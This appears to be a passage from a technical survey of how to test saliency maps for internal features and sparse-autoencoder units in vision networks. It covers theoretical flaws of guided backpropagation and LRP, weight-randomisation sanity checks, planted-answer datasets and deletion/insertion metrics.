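The activation never differs from x by more than 0.01, but the gradient ranges from −9 to 11. A gradient map of this feature correctly shows the effect of tiny changes to x but is almost useless for predicting the effect of covering x. Integrated Gradients averages out the ripple if it uses enough steps. In real networks, some noise usually remains. Researchers generally attribute it to sharp fluctuations of this kind, according to Lundstrom and colleagues.

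They also prove that for a common class of functions, Integrated Gradients itself can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the image. The function min(x₁, x₂) shows how this can happen. With a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives all the credit to x₁ at the input (1, 1.01), because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path, and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1). The Shapley value of each variable is 0.5 in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example with the input (1, 3), and concede that preferring either method's answer seems somewhat subjective. For feature maps, it is therefore worth repeating the calculation on slightly altered copies of the photograph before drawing conclusions from a bright spot.

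### Guided backpropagation and the input image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the clean maps of guided backpropagation can be mostly copies of the input.

Their theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, in which all weights are random and centred on zero. If the number of filters is large enough, the guided backpropagation map of any output is approximately the input image. This happens in two steps:

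1. At each patch of the image, the forward pass activates only the filters that respond positively to the patch. On average, these filters resemble the patch.
2. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals from above, so it adds up the active filters with positive weights only. Their random differences cancel, and the patch remains.

The plain gradient keeps weights of both signs, so the patch cancels too and the map is noise, which is the correct result for a network with random weights. Nie and colleagues estimate that with filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. The filters must be small, and in their experiments a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units recovered the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution gives noise in the simple network, but it also partly recovers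 the image once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small window.

The theorem also applies to internal features of such a random network. The proof relies only on the output being a weighted sum of hidden units, and the value of a unit in the next layer before its ReLU is also such a sum. The map of a convolutional unit would just recover the part of the image inside its receptive field.

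The assumption of random weights matters more, since people want to explain trained networks. Nie and colleagues extend the result to a trained VGG-16 with an approximate argument. They reason that the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that any two neurons in the first fully connected layer then get almost the same map. If they are right, guided backpropagation is a poor way to tell those neurons' features apart. Their direct evidence is weak, however, because they show that two randomly chosen neurons have similar distributions of weights, which can be true even when the large weights are in different places.

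Their experiments on class scores are more convincing. Across 10,000 photographs, the guided maps of two randomly chosen classes differed much less than the gradient maps did. In another test, they altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map barely did. Concept scores can be checked in a similar way, by computing guided maps of "leg colour", "beak colour" and "wing pattern" on one photograph. If the maps look alike, bright legs in the "leg colour" map are no evidence that the score measures leg colour.

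### Backward rules that lose the identity of the feature

Several versions of LRP and related methods pass down only positive contributions. With z_ij as the contribution of unit i to unit j, as before, this rule sends unit i the amount

R_{i←j} = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

where z⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that in deep networks, this makes the maps of different outputs increasingly similar.

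In a small example, each layer has two units. Every unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that layer. The table shows this for two features, A and B, that start in different units at the top.

| Layers passed | Map of A | Map of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

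After three layers, the maps are almost identical. If the shares were 120% and −20%, A's map after three layers would be 1.872 and −0.872, and B's would be −0.872 and 1.872. Negative shares keep the maps distinct, but they can make the scores large and erratic. Sixt and colleagues saw the same trade-off in LRP rules that give more weight to negative contributions.

In the general case, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. The theorem shows that the product of infinitely many such matrices has rank 1 if they approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A rank-1 product turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. Real networks have finitely many layers, so their maps become similar but not identical. The maps also become similar more slowly through convolutional layers than through fully connected ones. With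 1 × 1 filters, they become similar only within each position, so two features active in different places can still have different maps.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by starting the backward pass from random vectors at a chosen layer and comparing the directions of the resulting maps. Most of the modified rules produced maps with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that two maps differ at most in scale. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a method that passes down differences from a reference image. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and methods that only alter the input don't have this problem.

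This result applies unusually well to features, because the same backward pass produces a feature-level map, starting from one vector at a hidden layer. The danger is smaller for features near the input, because the signal passes through fewer layers.

Users of LRP have responded by applying the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and mostly positive rules in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that this helped in VGG-16, but only by making regions of the map brighter or darker. The details within each region stayed the same, and in ResNet-50 the overall problem remained. Mixing rules doesn't help for a feature inside the convolutional layers, because the backward pass starts below the layers that use the basic rule. Another response is to subtract the map of the competing classes. This makes the difference between two maps visible but, according to Sixt and colleagues,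 doesn't remove the cause of the problem. A feature also has no obvious competitor to subtract.

The theorem doesn't cover LRP rules that retain negative contributions, so these results don't discredit every LRP map. The experiments used convolutional networks, so they don't establish whether AttnLRP in a transformer loses information about which feature it is explaining. A direct test would be to start AttnLRP's backward pass from several features at the same patch and compare the maps.

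### Questions that a complete map cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, completeness guarantees very little about what a score means. They consider methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

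Their questions are about what happens near the current input, such as whether the activation rises or falls when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. Each feature below has a single input with value 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Feature | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Effect of a small rise in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = x | 1 | 1 | rises |
| z = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | −1 | falls |
| z = max(x, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | rises |

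With one input, completeness requires the score to equal z(1) − z(0), which doesn't determine the slope at x = 1. The first two features have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in x, and the first and third behave identically near x = 1 but have different scores.

The theorem generalises this to any two local behaviours and any rule for deciding between them from the score. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every network with the first behaviour, its guaranteed rate for networks with the second is at most 20%, which guessing without looking at the map can match. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible networks include functions that have the chosen behaviour near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

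The proof doesn't require the output to be a class score, so it also applies to features deep in a network. It doesn't apply to a first-layer neuron, which is only a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

A method that can't be guaranteed to work on every possible network might still work on trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable range of baselines. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

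The image results give little evidence about whether a map highlights the right region. The tests varied individual pixels, typically by up to 10% of each pixel's range, whereas a claim such as "this score depends on the legs" is about large changes to a whole region.

One can also defend complete methods as meant to compare the input with a baseline, not to predict small changes. This defence works for a feature with one input. But the AND and OR features show that, with two inputs, you can't even tell from a complete score what happens when one input returns to its baseline value.

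For very small changes, the plain gradient is provably reliable where it exists. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. They calculate how many runs this takes if the activation can't change faster than L times the input. With n random changes of size up to δ, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε on the activation is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

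and the test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect the influence of one pixel with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that can vary independently, they estimate about 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially. Changing a whole region in one planned way takes far fewer, but tests only that change. The guarantee also excludes JumpReLU and TopK units, whose activations can jump.

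### The softmax argument

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise an objection to class maps that mostly doesn't affect feature maps. A classifier turns its raw class scores (logits) into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. Suppose two classes have the logits x₁ and x₂. Adding 5x₃ to both leaves every probability unchanged, but the gradient of each logit with respect to x₃ rises from 0 to 5. Anyone can therefore make the logit maps look like almost anything without changing any prediction.

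*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered VGG19. Grad-CAM maps of the logit for a soccer ball highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, but the alteration did not change maps of the probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logit maps of ordinary classifiers look sensible because the logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class. They don't conclude that the maps are arbitrary in practice. In their experiments, training a network to model its images more closely improved the gradient maps, and training it to model them less closely made the maps worse. So a sensible-looking map may be partly a by-product of what the network has learned about images in general.

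The argument fails for an ordinary feature because the map explains the activation itself. Adding 5x₃ to a "leg colour" score produces a different score that depends on x₃, so its map should change. The same holds for neurons and SAE units, even if later layers cancel the addition and the network's predictions stay the same.

An exception is a model that applies a softmax to a group of features, for example to make the probabilities of all leg colours add up to 1. As with logits, adding the same amount to every colour's raw score then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the map for the raw score of "black" can include influences that raise every colour equally. Mapping the difference between the raw scores for "black" and "brown" removes these shared influences, and unlike the probability, the difference doesn't level off near 1.

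## Tests with randomised weights and planted answers

Proofs can show that a saliency method is faulty, but mostly for small or idealised networks. On a full-sized network, researchers can test a method if they know part of the right answer in advance. They can randomise the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned and should change its maps. They can also build images in which only one region is informative and check whether the maps highlight it.

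### Replacing learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed class maps for a trained network, replaced some of its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again for the same images. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, a convolutional network for ordinary photographs. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

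The cascading version of the test randomises the output layer first, then the layers below it in turn until the whole network is random. Another version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others intact, to show which layers a map depends on.

The comparison of the maps used rank correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order, computed once with signed scores and once with absolute values. It also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns of light and dark in small windows, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

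| Method | Maps after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | clearly different |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | almost unchanged |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs changed, but the object's outline remained |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it has the same weakness as guided backpropagation.

The mixed result in the last row comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose three pixels have the values 4, 0 and 1. Random gradients of 1, 2 and −1 give the scores 4, 0 and −1, while gradients of −1, 1 and 2 give −4, 0 and 2. In both maps, the score is largest in absolute value at the brightest pixel and zero at the dark one, although the gradients are unrelated. In Inception v3, the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation between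 absolute values stayed high. A map that shows only absolute values therefore hides the changes in sign. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map. They add that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. The same test would work for a single concept score, by shuffling only the "leg colour" labels and retraining.

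Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Convolution can produce this effect. In a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. Pixels in a uniform area have the same pattern of active positions, and so the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. A network that has learned nothing about wings can therefore produce a map with a crisp outline of a wing.

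### The dispute about the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test ranks methods very differently from a test that alters the image. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, even though guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test.

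One of the two reasons they give for this is that noisy maps do well under SSIM. Two unrelated maps have an SSIM close to zero, so a program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which makes them seem more sensitive to the weights than they are.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Suppose the last trained layer has equal numbers of strong and weak channels, and the strong ones are at least five times as active. A unit in the random layer above adds up their activations with random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that if the strong channels' total contribution is positive, the weak channels' contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 6%. The regions that activated the strong channels therefore usually still dominate the output,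 and a faithful map should still highlight them. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores remained correlated with the original ones.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that a larger change doesn't mean a better method.

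Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. This reduced the advantage of gradient methods, but the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. Noise of this kind seems to explain only part of the difference.

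Their other version doesn't compare the maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p_b log p_b

where p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network. If H rises from 2 to 2.5, for example, the method scores 0.25. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. However, a purely random map sometimes ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, so this version isn't a dependable way to rank methods either. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of all three versions, by how consistently they responded to small and large disturbances. The ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the new versions were usually better than the original.

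Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues count all the methods as passing the yes-or-no test, including guided backpropagation, whose maps Adebayo and colleagues had described as unchanged. Even a yes-or-no result therefore depends on how much change one requires.

The choice of images also affects the results. In a photograph of a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because the object has most of the edges. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this by combining two objects in each image and training networks to recognise only one of them. Gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object the network was trained to recognise, while maps from the comparison networks covered both objects. Guided backpropagation can therefore carry some information about what a network has learned, although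 it fails the original test.

### Adapting the test to an internal feature

These experiments used class scores, and repeating them for an internal feature without adapting them would give misleading results. The layers above a feature do not affect its activation, so randomising them should not change its map.

| Change | What a faithful map should do |
|---|---|
| Randomise the layers above the feature | stay identical |
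| Randomise the layers below the feature | change |
| Switch to a feature with a different driving region | change |

To test the second row, the researcher keeps the feature's own weights and randomises the layers below it, starting with the first. This also avoids Binder and colleagues' main objection, because it disrupts the strong activations that would otherwise persist. For an SAE unit, the researcher keeps the encoder and randomises the host model. The unit may then become inactive, so the target scalar should be its value before the ReLU, at a fixed position. Signed maps are preferable, scaled by their typical score rather than their largest. Repeating the test with several random draws shows how much the result varies by chance.

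Comparing two features on one image is a more demanding test, and it leaves the trained network intact. A researcher could use an image of a bird beside a coffee cup and choose one unit that responds to each. If covering the bird affects only the first unit and covering the cup affects only the second, the units have different driving regions. If the method then produces nearly the same map for both, its output depends little on which feature it is meant to explain, as Sixt and colleagues' theorem predicts for some LRP rules. The researcher needs to cover the objects first because similar maps could otherwise mean that the two units share a driving region.

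Forcing maps to differ can make them less faithful. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces a competition between classes, which uses the gradients of all class scores to remove pixels that are irrelevant to the chosen class. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the randomisation tests. A similar competition between features could remove real evidence. If "leg colour" and "beak colour" both depend on the bird's head, the head could disappear from one of the maps, which would hide the fault the researcher is looking for.

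### Gradients on an empty block

Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it highlights the right place. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built the BlockMNIST dataset to test this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image, so it provides no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

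The networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and setting every pixel of the uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradient maps of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this explanation, they trained the same kinds of network on images where the digit was always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and little of the other block.

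A simple digit detector shows how leakage can arise:

z = x₁ + x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the digit is at the top and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the digit is at the bottom and 0 otherwise. The gradient is 1 for both positions, wherever the digit is. This correctly describes the effect of small changes, since adding a faint digit to the empty position would raise the activation, but it is misleading as an explanation of what activated the detector in this image. Gradient times input would give the empty position a score of zero. In BlockMNIST, however, the uninformative block contains lines, so multiplying by its pixels won't necessarily remove the leakage there.

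Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The signal appears in one of the first d/2 blocks of the input, while the other d/2 blocks contain only noise. They showed that there is an optimal classifier whose gradient has the same size on every block where the signal could appear and is zero on the rest. In an experiment with ten blocks of one number each, a network with 10,000 hidden units classified every test example correctly. Its gradients were equal on all five possible signal positions, so only a fifth of the total gradient was on the position that contained the signal.

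Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the image did not have this problem. Their gradients highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST and only the correct position in the ten-number experiment. Leakage therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the attribution method.

These were class maps, but the detector shows that an internal feature can have the same problem if it responds to something that can appear in different places, as most wings and wheels can. When the gradient map of a wing unit highlights a patch of sky, the unit may be responding to the sky, or it may be that it would respond to a wing if one appeared there. Covering the sky would distinguish these two cases.

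### Planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a misleading clue in photographs by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned the clue, they showed it backgrounds without animals, and it classified 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with.

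They then compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps. One gave all the credit to the background. The other weighted the background by the attribution for the same background without an animal. The table shows the average SSIM (1 is a perfect match) for some of the methods.

| Method | Background only | Weighted background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
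| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the misleading background. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies between noisy copies of the image, gives a reason for caution because it matches one ideal map best and the other almost worst. A method also scores higher against the weighted map if it treats a background the same way with and without an animal, as a method that traces any texture would. The scores alone do not show whether the maps would have left out the background if the network had ignored it.

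The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same images from networks trained with the right and wrong labels. The maps had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, so someone looking at one could hardly tell that the label had been wrong.

In the background experiment, the researchers knew which clue to look for. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations have often confirmed clues people already suspected, but seem poor at revealing unexpected ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may still be effective when the clue is unknown, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation in that situation.

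Both situations arise when people check a feature's name. If the name is "leg colour", they know where to look, so checking whether the map highlights the legs is like testing for a known clue. If the map doesn't highlight the legs, it is harder to find out what the score depends on instead. When the map highlights the head, for example, the score could depend on the head's shape, its colour, or its contrast with the background. Some clues, such as a slight blur across the whole photograph, aren't confined to a region that a map could highlight.

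### Concept models trained on playing cards

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* tests concept scores directly. The researchers suspected that earlier maps had missed the named bird parts because of the training data. Some labels were wrong and some concepts always occurred together, so a network could be trained without associating each concept with its own part of the image. The researchers created images of three playing cards in which every labelled card was visible, and trained CBMs to identify the cards and then the poker hand.

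There were three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images. In "random cards", any three of the 52 cards could appear together. In "poker cards", the types of hand were equally common, which made some combinations more frequent than others. "Class-level poker cards" used only 11 cards in six fixed hands:

| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥ 3♥ 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣ 4♦ 4♠ |
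| Straight | 3♥ 4♣ 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦ 6♦ 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣ 5♦ 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠ 5♦ 10♥ |

The concept scores were at least 99.9% accurate in all three versions. For each concept, the researchers made LRP maps and measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the named card. An even spread would put a third on each.

| Network | Positive relevance on the named card |
|---|---|
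| CBM, random cards | 70–80% for most concepts |
| CBM, poker cards | 70–80% for most concepts |
| CBM, class-level poker cards | low for most concepts |
| Same design, trained without concept labels | about 30–40% |

In the random and poker versions, the most relevant pixels were the symbols on the named card. Most concepts had only 10–30% of their negative relevance on that card, and the rest was spread over the others. The network trained without concept labels serves as a control because it had the same design, but its units did not represent particular cards. Its relevance was spread over all three cards, so LRP doesn't highlight the right card automatically.

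With fixed hands, only the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades had convincing maps. The Five of Clubs also had a high share, but this may be a coincidence, because the maps for the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts highlighted the Five of Clubs too.

Some of the poor maps are understandable. The Two and Four of Hearts appear only in the straight flush, so a network can identify either one from the other. The researchers say the map for the Four of Clubs succeeded because that card appears in two hands, with different cards each time. But the same is true of the Three of Hearts and the Four of Diamonds, and their maps were not successful. Varied combinations seem to help, but they don't fully explain which concepts the network learned to locate.

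The experiment is still good evidence that the features, rather than LRP, caused most of the failures. All three versions used the same attribution method and network design, and the maps highlighted the right cards when the training images separated the concepts. However, the networks trained on fixed hands may have computed their scores in a way that LRP traces poorly. Covering the named card and measuring its score would test this directly.

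A well-placed map doesn't show that a score represents only its own concept. The researchers trained small helper networks to predict each card's presence from the scores for other cards. In the version with fixed hands, the score for the Four of Clubs could accurately predict whether the Six and Nine of Diamonds were present, although neither ever appears in a hand with the Four of Clubs. The score can carry this extra information because it can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a true label is only yes or no. Raman and colleagues, cited in the paper, likewise found that CBMs tend to learn the combinations of concepts in their training data.

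The researchers repeated the experiment with CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, using 13 findings as concepts. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. The concept scores were about 75% accurate, far less accurate than those for playing cards.

Guided Grad-CAM maps were compared with outlines drawn by two radiologists. In example images, the maps differed clearly between findings, and most of them highlighted pixels inside the outlines. Across all images, however, even the finding with the highest overlap had on average just under 40% of its positive relevance inside the outline. The share of negative relevance inside the outlines was almost the same, so the overlap may partly reflect where the method puts relevance of any kind. A large outline would also contain more relevance by chance.

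The researchers then trained on X-rays with only the most common combination of three, four or five findings. The maps for all the findings in an image highlighted similar regions. For some findings, such as lung opacity, this raised the share inside the outline, because the shared region happened to be the right one for that finding. The share for one concept can therefore improve while the network gets worse at separating concepts. Comparing the maps of all concepts on the same image reveals this.

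These results are weaker than those for playing cards because they rely on Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. But the method was the same for both sets of X-rays, so the choice of method doesn't easily explain why the maps became more alike when the findings always occurred together.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

In benchmarks from 2026, researchers plant features by adding together known directions to make artificial activation vectors. They then train an SAE on the vectors and check whether its units match those directions. This tests whether each unit represents one real feature. If a unit mixes two features, even a faithful map may highlight a wing in one image and a wheel in another, and no single name will fit the unit.

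*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic vectors that have 100 entries but contain 3,200 planted features, of which about 20 are active at a time. Three types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance in the vectors but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them with one of the two methods used to generate the data. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that SAE units correspond to real features.

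Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, make the planted features more realistic, for example by letting some occur together and arranging others in a hierarchy. They also find that better reconstruction does not always come with better units. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 planted features to check whether common quality scores for SAEs reflect true quality. One of its measures of true quality pairs units with planted directions and averages the similarity of each pair. Another compares when a unit and its best-matching feature are active, using the F1 score

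F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the unit's activations that coincide with the feature, and R is the share of the feature's activations that the unit catches. A unit that is active on all 100 vectors containing a feature and on 100 others has P = 0.5, R = 1 and F1 = 0.67.

These benchmarks can't test feature-level saliency maps because the benchmarks start with vectors, which have no pixels or tokens to highlight. A benchmark for maps would have to plant the features in the inputs, train a host model on those inputs, and establish which part of each input drives each SAE unit.

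### From planted to natural features

Planting an answer determines which part of an image is informative, but the network may still use something else. To check for this, Shah and colleagues erased the uninformative block, and Adebayo and colleagues tested backgrounds without animals. Without such a check, a map that misses the planted region could correctly describe a network that learned an unexpected shortcut.

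For a natural feature, nobody knows in advance which region of the input drives it, and that region may be much less tidy than a playing card. A wing merges into the body, a texture can cover the whole image, and the "Despair" unit reportedly needs two separate objects. The networks also differ, so LRP's success with a small convolutional network is weak evidence of how well other LRP rules work in a large transformer.

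Failures on planted examples carry over to natural features more readily than successes do. BlockMNIST shows that a gradient map can highlight an empty region even when the network is almost perfectly accurate, so this could explain any strange map. By contrast, a success rate on playing cards doesn't give the probability that a map of a wing unit is right. Brocki and Chung came closer to natural conditions by planting coloured squares in real photographs and mapping an internal direction, but a plain square has a sharper outline and a more uniform colour than most of the things people name features after.

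## Tests that remove or insert parts of the input

Researchers can test a saliency map without a planted answer by altering the photograph and measuring the feature's activation again. If the map highlights the left wing for a wing unit, covering that wing should lower the unit's activation, and showing only that wing should restore much of it. Deletion and insertion tests score a map on these two predictions.

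### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests in 2018 for class scores, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts. A deletion test for a feature has four steps:

1. Rank the patches by their scores in the map.
2. Cover the highest-ranked patch and record the target scalar.
3. Cover the next patch as well, and continue until the whole image is covered.
4. Plot the activation against the share of patches covered, and calculate the area under the curve.

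If the map is good, the activation in a deletion test falls early and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from the fully covered image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is better. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but activations have no fixed range, so it helps to divide them by the activation on the original image.

Suppose a photograph has four patches, two showing wings, one showing sky and one showing a branch. For the two wing units described earlier, the table gives the areas for a map that ranks the wing patches first and the average areas for a random order.

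| Unit | Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs at least one wing | wings first | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Needs at least one wing | random | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Needs both wings | wings first | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Needs both wings | random | 0.29 | 0.29 |

"Wings first" is the best order for both units, but a random order for the first unit gets a higher insertion score than "wings first" does for the second. These scores can therefore compare two maps of the same feature on the same image, but they can't show that one feature's map is more faithful than another's.

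Comparing each map with a random order helps, but how the scores are scaled still matters. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines class maps for vision transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. Retraining these models to imitate another model raised the maps' gain over a random order by 0.05 and 0.03. But the insertion area divided by the model's confidence was lower for the retrained models than for the unpruned model.

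A map can also score well on insertion while leaving out part of the driving region. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) show pixels that are sufficient for the output, and they score highly on insertion. When an image contains several objects of the same class, sensitivity-based methods highlight all of them, but a sufficient set may include only some. Similarly, for the unit that needs at least one wing, a map of a single wing shows enough to activate the unit but omits any other wings it responds to.

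These tests can also miss the opposite fault, highlighting too much. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares a compact map with one that also covers areas the network clearly didn't use. The compact map had an insertion score of 0.981 and the larger one 0.986, and both had a deletion score of 0.118. This is a serious weakness if we want to know whether a feature responds to a bird's legs or to the whole bird.

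Studies also differ in how much of the input they remove or insert before stopping. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that some use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) changes 5% of the tokens per step and records how often the predicted class flips. A feature has no predicted class, so one could instead record whether it becomes inactive.

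### Unfamiliar images and the choice of filling

Like random masks, these tests produce images unlike the training data, so the activation may fall because the wing is gone or because the network handles damaged images badly. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses blurred fillings to reduce this problem, but blurring doesn't remove all the information.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that this trade-off is general: fillings that remove information efficiently also make the image unlike the training images sooner. Deletion scores therefore depend strongly on the filling. Insertion scores depend on it less, but this is because the starting image is already so unusual that the test favours whichever map makes it resemble the training images in the fewest steps. A map that reveals a recognisable outline first could benefit from this even if the feature responds to texture.

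*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) compares ways to fill in the missing parts of the input when testing class maps of a ResNet-18. The comparison includes the paper's own saliency method, with and without a penalty that makes its masks smoother.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into blur | Insertion into grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
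| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Learned mask, smoothed | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask, unsmoothed | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The unsmoothed mask is the best map by insertion and the worst by deletion, where it does worse than even a random map. The paper calls deletion uninformative in most cases. One likely reason is that removing scattered pixels spoils the texture of the whole image, so any scattered map lowers the score quickly. Covering whole patches should reduce this effect.

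A control region helps separate the effect of losing the wing from the effect of the covering itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the patch where an SAE feature is most active, or the 3 × 3 block around it, and compares the result with blurring a random patch or block in the same image. The paper measures the effect on the classifier, but the same control works for the feature's own activation.

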